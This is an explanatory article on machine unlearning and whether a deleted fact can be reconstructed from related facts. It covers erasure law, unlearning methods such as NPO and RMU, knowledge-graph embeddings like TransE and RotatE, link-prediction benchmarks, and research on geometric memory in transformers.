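# Can machine unlearning remove a fact that a model can reconstruct from related facts?

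## Facts, embeddings and unlearning

Machine unlearning means editing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer holds a chosen part of what it learned. The idea grew out of data protection, because an organisation can delete a customer's record from its database and still run a model whose behaviour reflects that record. Much of the research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they are trained on vast amounts of internet text and can reproduce pieces of it, including personal details and copyrighted passages.

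A database stores each fact in its own place, so deleting a fact means emptying that place. A trained model instead has parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Short paper* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure rights in machine learning, points out that a model holds personal information only implicitly in those numbers. Facts also depend on one another. Someone who forgets a friend's age but remembers the year of birth can work out the age, and a model can similarly reconstruct a removed fact from related ones.

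### Facts and the vectors that stand for them

In this field, a fact is a statement of the form (subject, relation, object), called a triple. The triple (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) means "Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross". A knowledge graph is a set of triples. It is called a graph because it is usually drawn with a dot for each entity (a person, place or thing) and a labelled arrow from subject to object for each triple.

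A computer can store a knowledge graph as a list of triples or train a knowledge-graph embedding model on them. The model gives every entity and relation a vector (a row of numbers), called its embedding, and training adjusts these vectors until a fixed formula scores the triples in the graph above other triples. Language models also have embeddings, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Their layers combine the vectors of the text so far into what *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) calls a prefix representation, and the last stage of the model uses it to predict the next token.

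In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) treat a language model's knowledge as a graph, although the model contains no list of triples. They recover the graph by asking the model about candidate triples, with yes, no and unknown as the possible answers, and use the probabilities of the three answers to judge how confident the model is in each triple. Saying that a model "knows" a fact therefore means only that it gives the right answer, with some confidence, when asked.

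### Why people want facts removed

Privacy law is the best-known reason for unlearning. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, part of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, and laws in the United States and China contain similar rights. The European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. It describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights, yet most of the 764 organisations that answered its survey had received no requests in two years. More than half of them were public bodies, so the survey is little guide to how many requests AI developers receive.

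The law can apply to a model as well as to its training data. Grasshoff and colleagues quote an opinion in which the same board accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the model was not designed to disclose it.

Copyright is another motive for unlearning. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for training on their work, and a company that loses or settles may need to remove a book from a model already trained on it. It would then mostly need to remove the book's wording, since copyright protects the text of a novel but not the facts in it.

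Unlearning dangerous knowledge is a different problem because there is no list of documents to delete. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and proposed unlearning as a way to lower a model's score on them. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get around the refusals. A model without the knowledge would have little to reveal even then. The target is a whole field, which the questions only sample. In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that such work should have another name and that the term should be kept for removing a precisely specified part of the training data.

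### The retrained model and its substitutes

Yoon and colleagues defend a definition that starts from the training data, D. The forget set F is the part of D that the model should unlearn, and the retain set R is everything else. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which training from scratch on R alone would produce. Some papers call this model the oracle or gold model.

Exact unlearning means obtaining the retrained model itself. Since training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, two runs on the same data end with different parameters, and the formal definition therefore compares probability distributions: the unlearning procedure must produce each possible model exactly as often as retraining on R would. Approximate unlearning relaxes this and asks only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance of each other. One common version, borrowed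 from the theory of differential privacy, requires for every set S of possible outcomes that

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Researchers can also compare what the models do, in place of their parameters. Under either choice the retrained model remains the reference.

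Retraining is the obvious way to honour a deletion request, and for a small model it may be a good one. For a large language model, it means repeating one of the most expensive computations in the industry for each request. Another exact method, SISA, reduces the computation by dividing the training data into parts and saving intermediate copies of the model, so the developer has to redo only some of the training after a deletion. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, SISA's overhead is still prohibitive for large language models.

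Lawyers disagree about whether the cost of retraining justifies refusing an erasure request. Grasshoff and colleagues quote guidance in which the CNIL, the French data protection authority, observes that retraining is very expensive and concludes that "the request for erasure may in principle be rejected". They contrast this with the view of Juliussen and other legal scholars that Article 17 entitles a person to full retraining, because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. One compromise is to retrain periodically and handle several requests at once, which the CNIL allows, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. The person who asked then has to wait for the next retraining, which doesn't change copies of the old model that other companies have already adapted.

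### Three ways to edit a language model

Most unlearning research on language models therefore aims for an edit that takes hours or less and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Three methods recur in the experiments, but none has been proven to produce a model that resembles the retrained one.

Gradient ascent adjusts a model's parameters to increase the prediction loss on the forget set, which ordinary training would reduce. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent keeps changing the parameters just as strongly after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this soon reduces the model's general usefulness to zero and turns its output into gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

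Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their remedy. It also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but it measures each one against p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer. The loss for one example is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). The weight is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, an answer that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability receives a weight of about 0.02, so the method has almost finished with it. With β = 0.1, a value that experimenters often use, the weight at that point is still about 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tried both on TOFU, a set of questions and answers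 about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, only NPO combined with further training on the retain set came statistically close to the retrained model while keeping most of the model's general ability.

Li and colleagues' representation misdirection (RMU) trains a model so that its representations of forget-set text at one chosen layer move towards a single fixed random vector. A second term in the loss keeps the representations of retain-set text close to their original values. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented author from TOFU whose father is a florist and whose mother is a game developer. If the representations for both parents reach the random vector, the later layers cannot distinguish the parents, so the model must give the same answer for both or answer for neither.

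An early variant, called CUT, pushed towards a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge, rather than a random direction. It cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the virology score within that test dropped sharply because the edit also affected ordinary biology closely related to the dangerous material.

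All three methods act on the text in the forget set. No part of the procedure is meant to weaken a fact in the retain set, and a retain term, if the method has one, protects it. Developers want this for unrelated knowledge, but it is a problem when the retained fact helps to imply the deleted one.

### A fact that two other facts imply

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduces a data set in which such implications are easy to trace. It covers 100 invented people across four generations, with 400 facts about how they are related, 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules of family logic. The researchers decided against a real knowledge base because real ones have too many gaps. For example, one might record that country A borders country B but omit the reverse. Using invented people also let them train a language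 model on the whole data set and know what it had learned about the family and from where. They did this with four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

One case from this family is enough to show the problem. The target fact, the one to remove, is (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). The model has also learned two other facts:

- (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)
- (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)

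One of the 48 rules is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, so the rule implies the target fact, that Camila's child is Wyatt. The first two facts are its supporting facts, meaning retained facts from which someone can infer the target.

Suppose a developer applies gradient ascent only to the target fact, which the data set represents as the question "Who is Wyatt Ross to Camila Flores?" and the answer "Child". After a few steps, the model stops giving that answer. It may still name Xavier Ross as Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, because the procedure did not target those facts. Wu and colleagues consider an adversary who asks the model for those two facts and deduces the target from them, which requires no reasoning by the model. A more capable model might also combine the facts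 itself. They use the term "deep unlearning" for a removal that prevents the target from being deduced from the facts the model retains.

The rule is certain only because the data set was built that way. In a real family, Xavier might have had Wyatt with an earlier partner, so the supporting facts would make the target fact likely but not prove it. Much real knowledge can likewise be inferred from related facts but not proved. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer states who a company's chief executive is but may still describe one person attending the board meetings and signing the executive decisions. In another of their examples, a model has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Names can also provide evidence. People in the invented family normally carry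 their father's surname, so "Ross" would still hint at who Wyatt's father is after that fact was deleted.

How much it matters that a model can reconstruct a removed fact depends on why someone wanted it removed. Nobody can deduce the text of a novel from facts about its author, so a copyright holder has less to fear from inference than from memorised passages. A person who wants a family tie erased is worse off, because the tie is just as exposed if finding it takes two questions instead of one. If a developer tests only the direct question and then tells that person the fact has been deleted, the report is accurate about the model's answer but may mislead the person about their privacy.

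## How a knowledge-graph embedding predicts a fact it was never shown

Someone who gets the two supporting facts about Camila and Wyatt from a language model still has to combine them. A knowledge-graph embedding model makes this step unnecessary, because training arranges the vectors so that a fact implied by other facts usually gets a good score, even if it was not in the training data. This is easiest to see in TransE, one of the simplest such models.

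### Relations as steps between points

TransE dates from 2013, when Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed it as a way to fill gaps in large knowledge graphs. The vectors for entities and relations all have the same number of entries. For a true triple, adding the relation's vector to the subject's should give a point close to the object:

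subject + relation ≈ object.

The distance between the two sides is the triple's score. A small distance means the model treats the triple as likely to be true.

Training starts from random vectors. At each step, the program takes a true triple and makes a false one by replacing either the subject or the object with a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce the loss

max(0, γ + d(true triple) − d(false triple)),

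where d is the distance and γ, the margin, is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. Suppose γ is 1 and the true triple has a distance of 0.3. If the false triple's distance is 2.0, the loss is zero and the vectors stay where they are. If it is 0.8, the loss is 0.5, and the adjustment pulls subject + relation towards the true object and away from the false one. Bordes and colleagues also rescale every entity vector to length 1, because training could otherwise lower the loss just by making the vectors longer.

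Each entity has the same vector in all its triples, so a vector that fits one fact about a person also has to fit the others. On FB15k, a graph of 14,951 entities from the public database Freebase, TransE used 50 numbers per vector, or about 810,000 in total, to fit 483,142 training triples. That is fewer than two numbers per triple, so the model has little room to store the triples one by one.

### The Flores family in two dimensions

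Vectors with two entries are enough to show what happens to the fact about Camila and Wyatt. The example omits the rule about length 1 because only the differences between positions affect the distances.

If Camila is at (0, 0) and the vector for "husband" is (2, 0), the triple (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) places Xavier at (2, 0). If the vector for "father" is (1, −1), the triple (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) requires Wyatt + (1, −1) = (2, 0), so Wyatt is at (1, 1).

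The vector for "child" comes from other families. Take a mother whose husband is the father of her child, and suppose the training data contains all three facts. A step along "husband" followed by a step backwards along "father" leads from her to the child, so training on such families gives

child = husband − father = (2, 0) − (1, −1) = (1, 1).

Suppose a developer deletes (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) and trains a new model on everything else. None of these positions depended on the deleted triple, so Camila + child is still (1, 1), the same position as Wyatt, and the distance is 0. The new model gives the deleted fact the best possible score without having trained on it.

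If the developer deletes the father triple too, Wyatt's vector depends only on its random start and the randomly generated false triples, so the entity nearest to (1, 1) could be anyone. In a fuller graph, triples about his birthplace, job and other relatives would still affect his vector, so deleting the father triple might only make the prediction less reliable.

If Xavier also has a daughter, Dana, her father triple requires Dana + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which puts her at (1, 1) with Wyatt. TransE cannot separate the two if it fits both father triples exactly. Bordes and colleagues saw this as partly a strength, because siblings are close together in a family tree and a zero vector can represent the relation between them. A triple naming Dana as Wyatt's sister would therefore pull Wyatt back to (1, 1) after his own father triple was deleted. But siblings at the same point must get the same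 predicted birthplace and job. Training on those facts moves them apart but makes the father triples fit less well.

Fathers' child triples require another compromise. The triple (Xavier Ross, child, Wyatt Ross) fits exactly if child = (−1, 1), but mothers' triples fit exactly if child = (1, 1). Because of such compromises, a true triple in a real model rarely has a distance of exactly zero. The model ranks it first if its distance is smaller than those of the rival candidates.

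### Rotations, and the patterns each model can express

The calculation for Camila combined two patterns. It reversed "father", which requires an inverse relation, and chained two relations together, which is called composition. TransE handles both with addition and subtraction, but it fails on symmetric relations such as marriage, which hold in both directions. If x + r = y and y + r = x, then 2r = 0, so the vector for marriage has to be zero and every married couple has to share a point.

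*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) removed this restriction by replacing the step with a turn. Each entry of an entity's vector is a complex number, which is a point on a plane. A relation rotates each entry around the origin by a fixed angle, which can differ between entries, and a triple scores well if the rotated subject lands close to the object. With a single entry, if Camila is at 0° and "husband" is a turn of 90°, Xavier is at 90°. If "father" is a turn of 60°, Wyatt is at 30°. The turn for "child" is then 90° − 60° = 30°, which takes Camila to Wyatt as the step did.

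| Pattern | Example | TransE | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If x is married to y, y is married to x | Only with a zero vector | Every angle is 0° or 180° |
| Inverse | If x is y's husband, y is x's wife | The opposite vector | The opposite angles |
| Composition | My mother's husband is my father | The vectors add up | The angles add up |

RotatE does not solve the problem of siblings, because a rotation, like a step, leads back from a father to only one point.

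Sun and colleagues checked whether training produces these angles. In a model of word meanings, nearly all the angles for the relation "similar to" were 0° or 180°. The angles for the inverse relations "hypernym" and "hyponym" (a broader and a narrower term) cancelled out. In a model of Freebase facts, the turn from an award to its winner plus the turn from a person to the works they were nominated for matched the turn from the award to the nominated works. This last pattern is a tendency in the data, not a logical rule, because a winner may have been nominated for some works in connection with other awards. The model learned the tendency and can use it to reconstruct a fact just as it uses a rule.

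A small data set called Countries tests such chains. The model has to predict which of five world regions a country lies in. In the hardest version, it has to go from the country to a neighbour, from the neighbour to its subregion and from there to the region. RotatE scored 0.95 for the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. ComplEx, which cannot express composition, had scored 0.43. The gap was much smaller when Sun and colleagues trained the models in the same way and used a related measure, which gave 0.96 for TransE, 0.95 for RotatE and 0.88 for ComplEx. How well a model can recover a deleted fact therefore depends on the model and its training as well as on the facts that remain.

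### What a link-prediction score measures

Researchers usually test these models by link prediction. They hold back some of the graph's triples, train on the rest and have the model complete the missing ones. For (Camila Flores, child, ?), the model scores every entity in the graph as a possible object. The researchers remove any other children of Camila listed in the graph, because ranking one true answer above another is not a mistake, and then record Wyatt's rank. They repeat the test with the subject hidden instead of the object. Scores calculated this way are called filtered.

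Two numbers summarise the ranks. Hits@10 is the share of queries for which the right answer is in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so a first place counts twice as much as a second. If the right answers to three queries rank 1st, 2nd and 20th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.52, and Hits@10 is two thirds.

The model never trains on the facts in the test triples. Suppose an earlier model had trained on them, and its developer then deleted them from the data and retrained from scratch. The result would be the same kind of model that the benchmark tests, and Hits@10 would be the share of deleted facts that it still ranks in the top ten. Link-prediction scores, which researchers have used for more than a decade to measure how well models find missing facts, therefore also measure how well a model can recover deleted facts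 after full retraining.

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) test unlearning methods for these embeddings. They do not expect even a model retrained without the deleted facts to lose them completely, because facts in a graph predict one another. They therefore count only recovery beyond the retrained model's as a failure to forget.

Predicting a held-out fact is only partly comparable to reconstructing an erased one. A benchmark holds back a random sample of triples, about 7% in FB15k-237, so most facts about each entity stay in the training data. A request to erase everything about a person would remove much of that related information. The benchmark query also reveals part of the answer, since asking who Camila's child is assumes that she has one, which an outsider may not know.

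### The answers that FB15k gave away

Models scored high on FB15k because many of its test triples joined two entities that some training triple already joined. In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), Toutanova and Chen found that this was true of 80.9% of the test triples. For WN18, a similar benchmark of word meanings, the figure was 94.0%.

Most of these links stated the same fact in reverse. Freebase stored each fact as a pair of triples, for instance that *A Room with a View* was directed by James Ivory and that James Ivory directed *A Room with a View*. The random split often put one triple in the training set and the other in the test set. Bordes and colleagues had removed some reversed relations when they built FB15k, but many pairs remained in which the reverse relation had its own name.

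Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found the exact reverse of 70.3% of FB15k's test facts in its training set. They wrote a simple program, without any embeddings, that looked for pairs of relations whose entity pairs overlapped by more than 80% and copied answers from one relation to the other. It ranked the right answer first 71.6% of the time. The best embedding model in their tests reached 73.8%.

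Toutanova and Chen built FB15k-237 to remove these answers. They started with the 401 most frequent relations and kept only one from each group of near-duplicates or inverses, which left 237. They then removed every test triple whose two entities had a direct link of any kind in the training set. The MRR of their own model based on direct links dropped from 0.779 on FB15k to 0.063 on FB15k-237. RotatE's MRR is 0.797 on FB15k and 0.338 on FB15k-237.

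The leak made the data flawed for research on graph completion, but the inflated scores are useful for studying deletion. They show what happens when a developer removes one copy of a fact and overlooks the other. Deleting (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) achieves little if (Wyatt Ross, mother, Camila Flores) stays. The lower scores on FB15k-237 show what happens after a more careful deletion that also removes every direct link between the two entities.

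Leaving a whole relation out of training also gives limited protection. Bordes and colleagues trained TransE without 40 of FB15k's relations, then held the entity vectors constant and learned only the vectors for the missing relations. With ten examples of each relation, the model ranked the correct entity in its top ten for 18% of the facts it had not seen (Hits@10). Reversed copies of the missing relations, left among the other relations, probably helped. Someone with a trained model and a few known examples of a missing relation could still use them to look for its other facts.

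### How much today's models recover

WN18RR, the corrected version of WN18, has become a standard test along with FB15k-237, but the correction was incomplete. WN18RR still contains symmetric relations, and Akrami and colleagues found the reverse of about a third of its test triples in the training set. TransE ranks the right answer first on WN18RR only 5.1% of the time, but in the top ten 51% of the time. This is probably because TransE represents a symmetric relation as a step of zero, which leads from a word back to itself, so that word takes first place.

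Newer methods have raised the scores on both benchmarks. *Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Q-GNN, which gathers evidence from the triples around the subject when it receives a query. Other systems combine the graph with a language model. For example, *GS-Quant* (2026) turns entities into short codes that a language model can process. *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar system, ReaLM, with the highest MRR among the earlier methods it compares.

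| Model | FB15k-237 MRR | FB15k-237 Hits@10 | WN18RR MRR | WN18RR Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.332 | 53.1% | 0.226 | 50.1% |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 53.3% | 0.476 | 57.1% |
| Q-GNN | 0.408 | 59.3% | 0.572 | 66.5% |
| GS-Quant, best language model for each benchmark | 0.452 | 58.9% | 0.629 | 71.2% |
| ReaLM | 0.467 | 60.3% | – | – |

Wang and colleagues report an even higher MRR of 0.502 for their system, CoSC. But they calculated it over 22,850 queries, while the standard test has 40,932, two for each of the 20,466 test triples. Their evaluation seems to have credited CoSC for finding any one of several right answers, so its score isn't comparable with the others.

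Even the scores in the table are only roughly comparable. *Recipe-Controlled Decoder Audit for Structural Knowledge-Graph Completion* (2026) treats published results as "orientation points, not recipe-matched competitors", because each team trains its models differently. For example, an earlier implementation of TransE had an MRR of 0.294 on FB15k-237. Sun and colleagues raised it to 0.332, almost level with RotatE, by using harder false triples and a different loss.

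A language model may well have read the "missing" facts in FB15k-237 during its original training, because the dataset's entities also appear in Wikipedia. Its score would then reflect memorized facts as well as inference from the graph. TransE, RotatE and Q-GNN give a safer estimate of what a model could still infer after being retrained without a fact, although He and colleagues used a language model to label the entity types in FB15k-237.

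A model trained without a fact still puts the right answer in its top ten more than half the time on FB15k-237. Random guessing among the 14,541 entities would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Akrami and colleagues also tested AMIE, a program that uses no embeddings and instead searches a graph for explicit rules, such as that people tend to have the same citizenship as their parents. It reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.308, compared with 0.337 for RotatE in the same study. Anyone with the remaining facts and a list of rules could therefore recover much of what the embedding models recover.

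The useful evidence can also be several links away in the graph. When He and colleagues let Q-GNN search up to three links from the subject on WN18RR, its MRR was 0.492, and with six links it rose to 0.580. Part of the gain came from reaching more of the right answers, since the model scores only entities within its search range. But a developer who deleted only the triples next to the target would leave much of this evidence in place.

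### The direction of the question

An average over all relations hides large differences. Akrami and colleagues divided the relations by how many subjects share an object and how many objects share a subject. "Father" would be many-to-one, because many people can have the same father but each has only one. These are RotatE's Hits@10 scores on FB15k-237:

| Type of relation | Test triples | Finding the subject | Finding the object |
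|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 192 | 59% | 59% |
| One-to-many | 1,293 | 68% | 14% |
| Many-to-one | 4,285 | 17% | 87% |
| Many-to-many | 14,696 | 47% | 61% |

The models do best when a question has only one right answer. For a many-to-one relation such as place of birth, RotatE is much better at finding where a given person was born than at finding a particular person born in a given place. The 87% score is for the first task, which is the greater concern for someone who wants to keep their birthplace private.

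Some of that success comes from guessing common answers. Toutanova and Chen tested a model that ignores the entity in the query and ranks candidates only by how often each fills the same position in the relation. If many people in the graph are American, for example, it suggests the United States for everyone's nationality. This model reached an MRR of 0.235 on FB15k-237, and their best embedding model, trained on the same triples, reached only 0.266. Later models have widened the gap, but a correct answer can still rank in the top ten more because it is common in the graph than because of anything the model learned about the person.

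### Facts that other facts do not settle

TransE's lists of candidate answers show the difference between inferring a fact and making a plausible guess. For the rapper Lil Wayne's birthplace, the model in Bordes and colleagues' study listed New Orleans first, which is correct, followed by Atlanta, Austin and St. Louis. For the positions in Costa Rica's football team, it listed forward, defender, midfielder and goalkeeper, then pitcher and infielder, which are baseball positions. These answers come from what the model has learned about similar people and teams.

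A year of birth is harder to recover than a family tie. The birth years of Wyatt's parents, siblings or children narrow his own to a range, but many years in that range fit equally well. After the model is retrained without the birth-year triple, Wyatt's vector reflects his remaining facts, and the years closest to the predicted point are likely to be the birth years of people with similar relatives. The model can therefore place him in the right generation but still be unable to distinguish 1961 from 1964.

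Link-prediction scores can make such a guess look like knowledge. Suppose the retained facts narrow the year to 20 equally likely possibilities. A model that ranks them in random order has the right year in its top ten half the time, and its expected MRR is about 0.18, but it ranks the right year first only one time in 20. For facts like this, Hits@1, the share of right answers in first place, better indicates what an adversary would learn.

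Deleting a fact and retraining the model can therefore remove Wyatt's exact year of birth, even though it fails to remove his tie to Camila. It fails for the birth year too if a retained fact carries the same information, such as his age on a known date.

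## Whether language models store facts in their geometry

TransE can learn a fact only by moving vectors, because it has nothing else to adjust. A language model also has weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers in the layers between its input and output. If these matrices store facts separately, like entries in a list, removing a fact could be as simple as deleting its entry. But if the facts are stored in the arrangement of the model's vectors, the model could give a deleted fact a high score for the same reason TransE does.

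### A lookup table or a map

Researchers often picture a model's memory as a lookup table, which they call associative memory. Each item u has a vector Φ(u) of length 1, and the vectors are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is close to zero. (To get a dot product, multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results.) A weight matrix W holds the facts, with one term for each linked pair:

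W = sum of Φ(v)Φ(u)ᵀ over all linked pairs (u, v).

The score for answering v when asked about u is Φ(v)ᵀWΦ(u). It is about 1 if the pair is in the table and about 0 if it isn't. The vectors are arbitrary labels and contain no facts.

Suppose u stands for "Camila Flores, husband" and v for Xavier Ross. Subtracting Φ(v)Φ(u)ᵀ from W lowers this fact's score from 1 to 0 and barely changes any other score. Many methods for editing facts in language models assume that facts are stored in a table like W. ROME, one of the most widely used, treats a matrix in an early or middle layer as the table and adds a single term to it. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table in which the model looks up "The capital of France is" and finds "Paris".

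Geometric storage doesn't use W. The score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v), so training has to arrange the vectors so that linked items have large dot products. Suppose a model learns which stations are next to each other on a railway line that runs from A through B and C to D. It could place the stations on a circle of radius 1, at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The dot product of two points on this circle is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbouring stations score 0.87, A and C score 0.5, and A and D score 0. The scores therefore reflect how far apart any two stations are, even though the model was trained only on neighbouring pairs.

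A developer now has to move a station to delete the link between A and B. Moving B to 90° lowers its score with A to 0 and keeps its score with C at 0.87, but it gives B the same vector as D. Moving A to −60° does less harm, because A has no other neighbour.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives these two definitions. A lookup table retrieves facts precisely, while a geometric memory is approximate. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that real networks mix the two, and they see no clear way yet to separate them in a network with many layers.

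### Finding a path from its separate links

Their main experiment uses a "path-star" graph, in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. Each node is a single token, so its name contains no information about its position.

The model trains on two kinds of examples. The first kind gives a single link between a node and its neighbour, and these examples cover every link in both directions. The second kind gives a leaf, the node at the end of a path, and asks for the whole path from the centre to it. The researchers trained the model on 75% of the paths and tested it on the rest, so it had seen every link of a test path but never the complete path.

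The first step is the hardest because the model has to pick the one branch, out of as many as 10,000, that ends at the given leaf. A person with a list of the links would start at the leaf and work back to the centre, but the model has to output the first node before any of the others.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on three such graphs. The first had 5,000 paths of length 5, the second had 10,000 paths of length 6, and the third had 10,000 paths of length 10. The model's accuracy on the held-out leaves was as high as 100%, compared with 0.01% or 0.02% for guessing the branch. The model could also learn the first step when the researchers trained it on that step alone. Mamba, a different type of network, gave similar results.

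A model using a lookup table would have to chain all the lookups from the leaf back to the first node in one pass, without feedback on the intermediate steps. Earlier research suggests that such chains are very hard to learn. To check this, the researchers fixed the token embeddings at random values and trained only the rest of the network. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model still could not find the paths. They call this preliminary evidence that a lookup table is not enough.

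The trained embeddings suggest how the model succeeded. A leaf's vector was closer to the vector of the first node on its own path than to those of first nodes on other paths. This held even for test paths, whose leaf and first node had never appeared together in training. The pattern also appeared in a model trained only on single links, without any path examples. That model had learned which leaf belongs to which branch even though no training example required it.

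Suppose the training data had also stated that a certain leaf belongs to a certain branch, and a developer deleted that statement, kept the links and retrained the model. Their vectors would probably still end up close together, as Camila's and Wyatt's did in TransE, but this time in the kind of network used for language models.

### How single links give distances

Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from the graph's adjacency matrix, A, which has a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Multiplying A by itself gives A², which counts the two-step routes between nodes, and Aᵏ counts the k-step routes.

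A is also a weighted sum of patterns over the nodes, where the patterns come from its eigenvectors and the weights are its eigenvalues. Raising A to the power k keeps the patterns and raises each weight to the power k. If two patterns have weights of 2 and 1, the first is twice as strong in A but 32 times as strong in A⁵. The strongest patterns in the table of single links therefore dominate the table for long routes. A model that keeps mainly these patterns loses some detail about individual links but retains information about distance.

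Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in a simplified model with embeddings and no layers between them. When they trained it on the links of a ring, it used just two patterns, which together place the nodes around a circle. It had 100 numbers for each node, more than there were nodes in the ring, so a lack of space did not limit it to two patterns. Transformers learned a rougher version of the same arrangement.

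It is less clear why a full network ends up with a geometric memory when it could use a lookup table. In small tests, a network with fixed embeddings learned the table in two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took 100 or more. For a sparse graph such as a ring, the table also takes up about as much space as the geometric arrangement. In one small network, a low learning rate with large random starting values produced a pure lookup table, and a higher learning rate made the result more geometric. Two developers could therefore train the same kind of network on the same facts with different settings and end up with different kinds of storage.

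Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that geometric storage "may impose limits" on editing and unlearning because the facts depend on one another, but they test neither. They also accept that the lookup table is a sufficient picture for unrelated facts.

### One vector for all of a person's facts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) study such unconnected facts in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* and still find geometric storage. In their setting, each of N subjects has one answer for each of R relations. The answers are random, except that within a relation each answer belongs to exactly one subject.

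They prove that a transformer with a single layer can store all N × R facts if each embedding has

d = 6R log N + 1

numbers. Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of subjects only about doubles the size of the vectors. The proof constructs such a model. A subject's embedding consists of R blocks, and each block holds a code for one answer. Wyatt's vector would have one block for his father, another for his birthplace and another for his job. The relation in the question determines which block the rest of the network reads. That part of the network, the selector, is small and contains no facts about anybody.

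The researchers then trained models to see whether ordinary training finds a similar solution. They used 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, for a maximum of 65,536 facts. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall at every number of relations they tried when the embeddings were learned, but 16 relations required vectors of 512 numbers when the embeddings were fixed at random values.

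A trained embedding resembles a superposition, a sum of vectors with one for each of the subject's attributes, and has no distinct blocks. The researchers could still separate the attributes by fitting a linear map from subject embeddings to answers for each relation. On subjects not used for the fitting, the maps were almost always right with learned embeddings and no better than chance with random ones.

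They also froze a trained network, drew a new set of random facts and calculated subject embeddings to encode them. The network answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly without further training. It could not have done so if its weight matrices had stored the old facts as a table.

In another test, they altered a subject's internal vector to change one attribute. The model mostly gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. Facts stored geometrically therefore don't always depend on one another. Here each fact about a subject has its own component of the vector, whereas B's single position on the railway line had to fit its links with both A and C.

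The components interfere with one another when the vectors are too short. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 numbers per vector, in about four in five errors the model answered a different question about the right subject, as if it gave Wyatt's job when asked for his birthplace. When a model with 48 numbers per vector answered wrongly, the correct answer had a median rank of third out of 4,096, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact.

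### Related and unrelated facts

Whether a model can reconstruct a deleted fact depends on how the facts are related and on how the model stores them. Suppose a developer deletes Wyatt's birthplace from a data set like Ravfogel and colleagues' and retrains the model. All the answers are random, so neither Wyatt's job nor his father's birthplace gives any information about where Wyatt was born. The only clue is that no two people share a birthplace. Someone who knew the other 4,095 birthplaces could find Wyatt's by elimination, but if the developer deleted 100 birthplaces, 100 candidates would remain and the model would have no basis for choosing between them.

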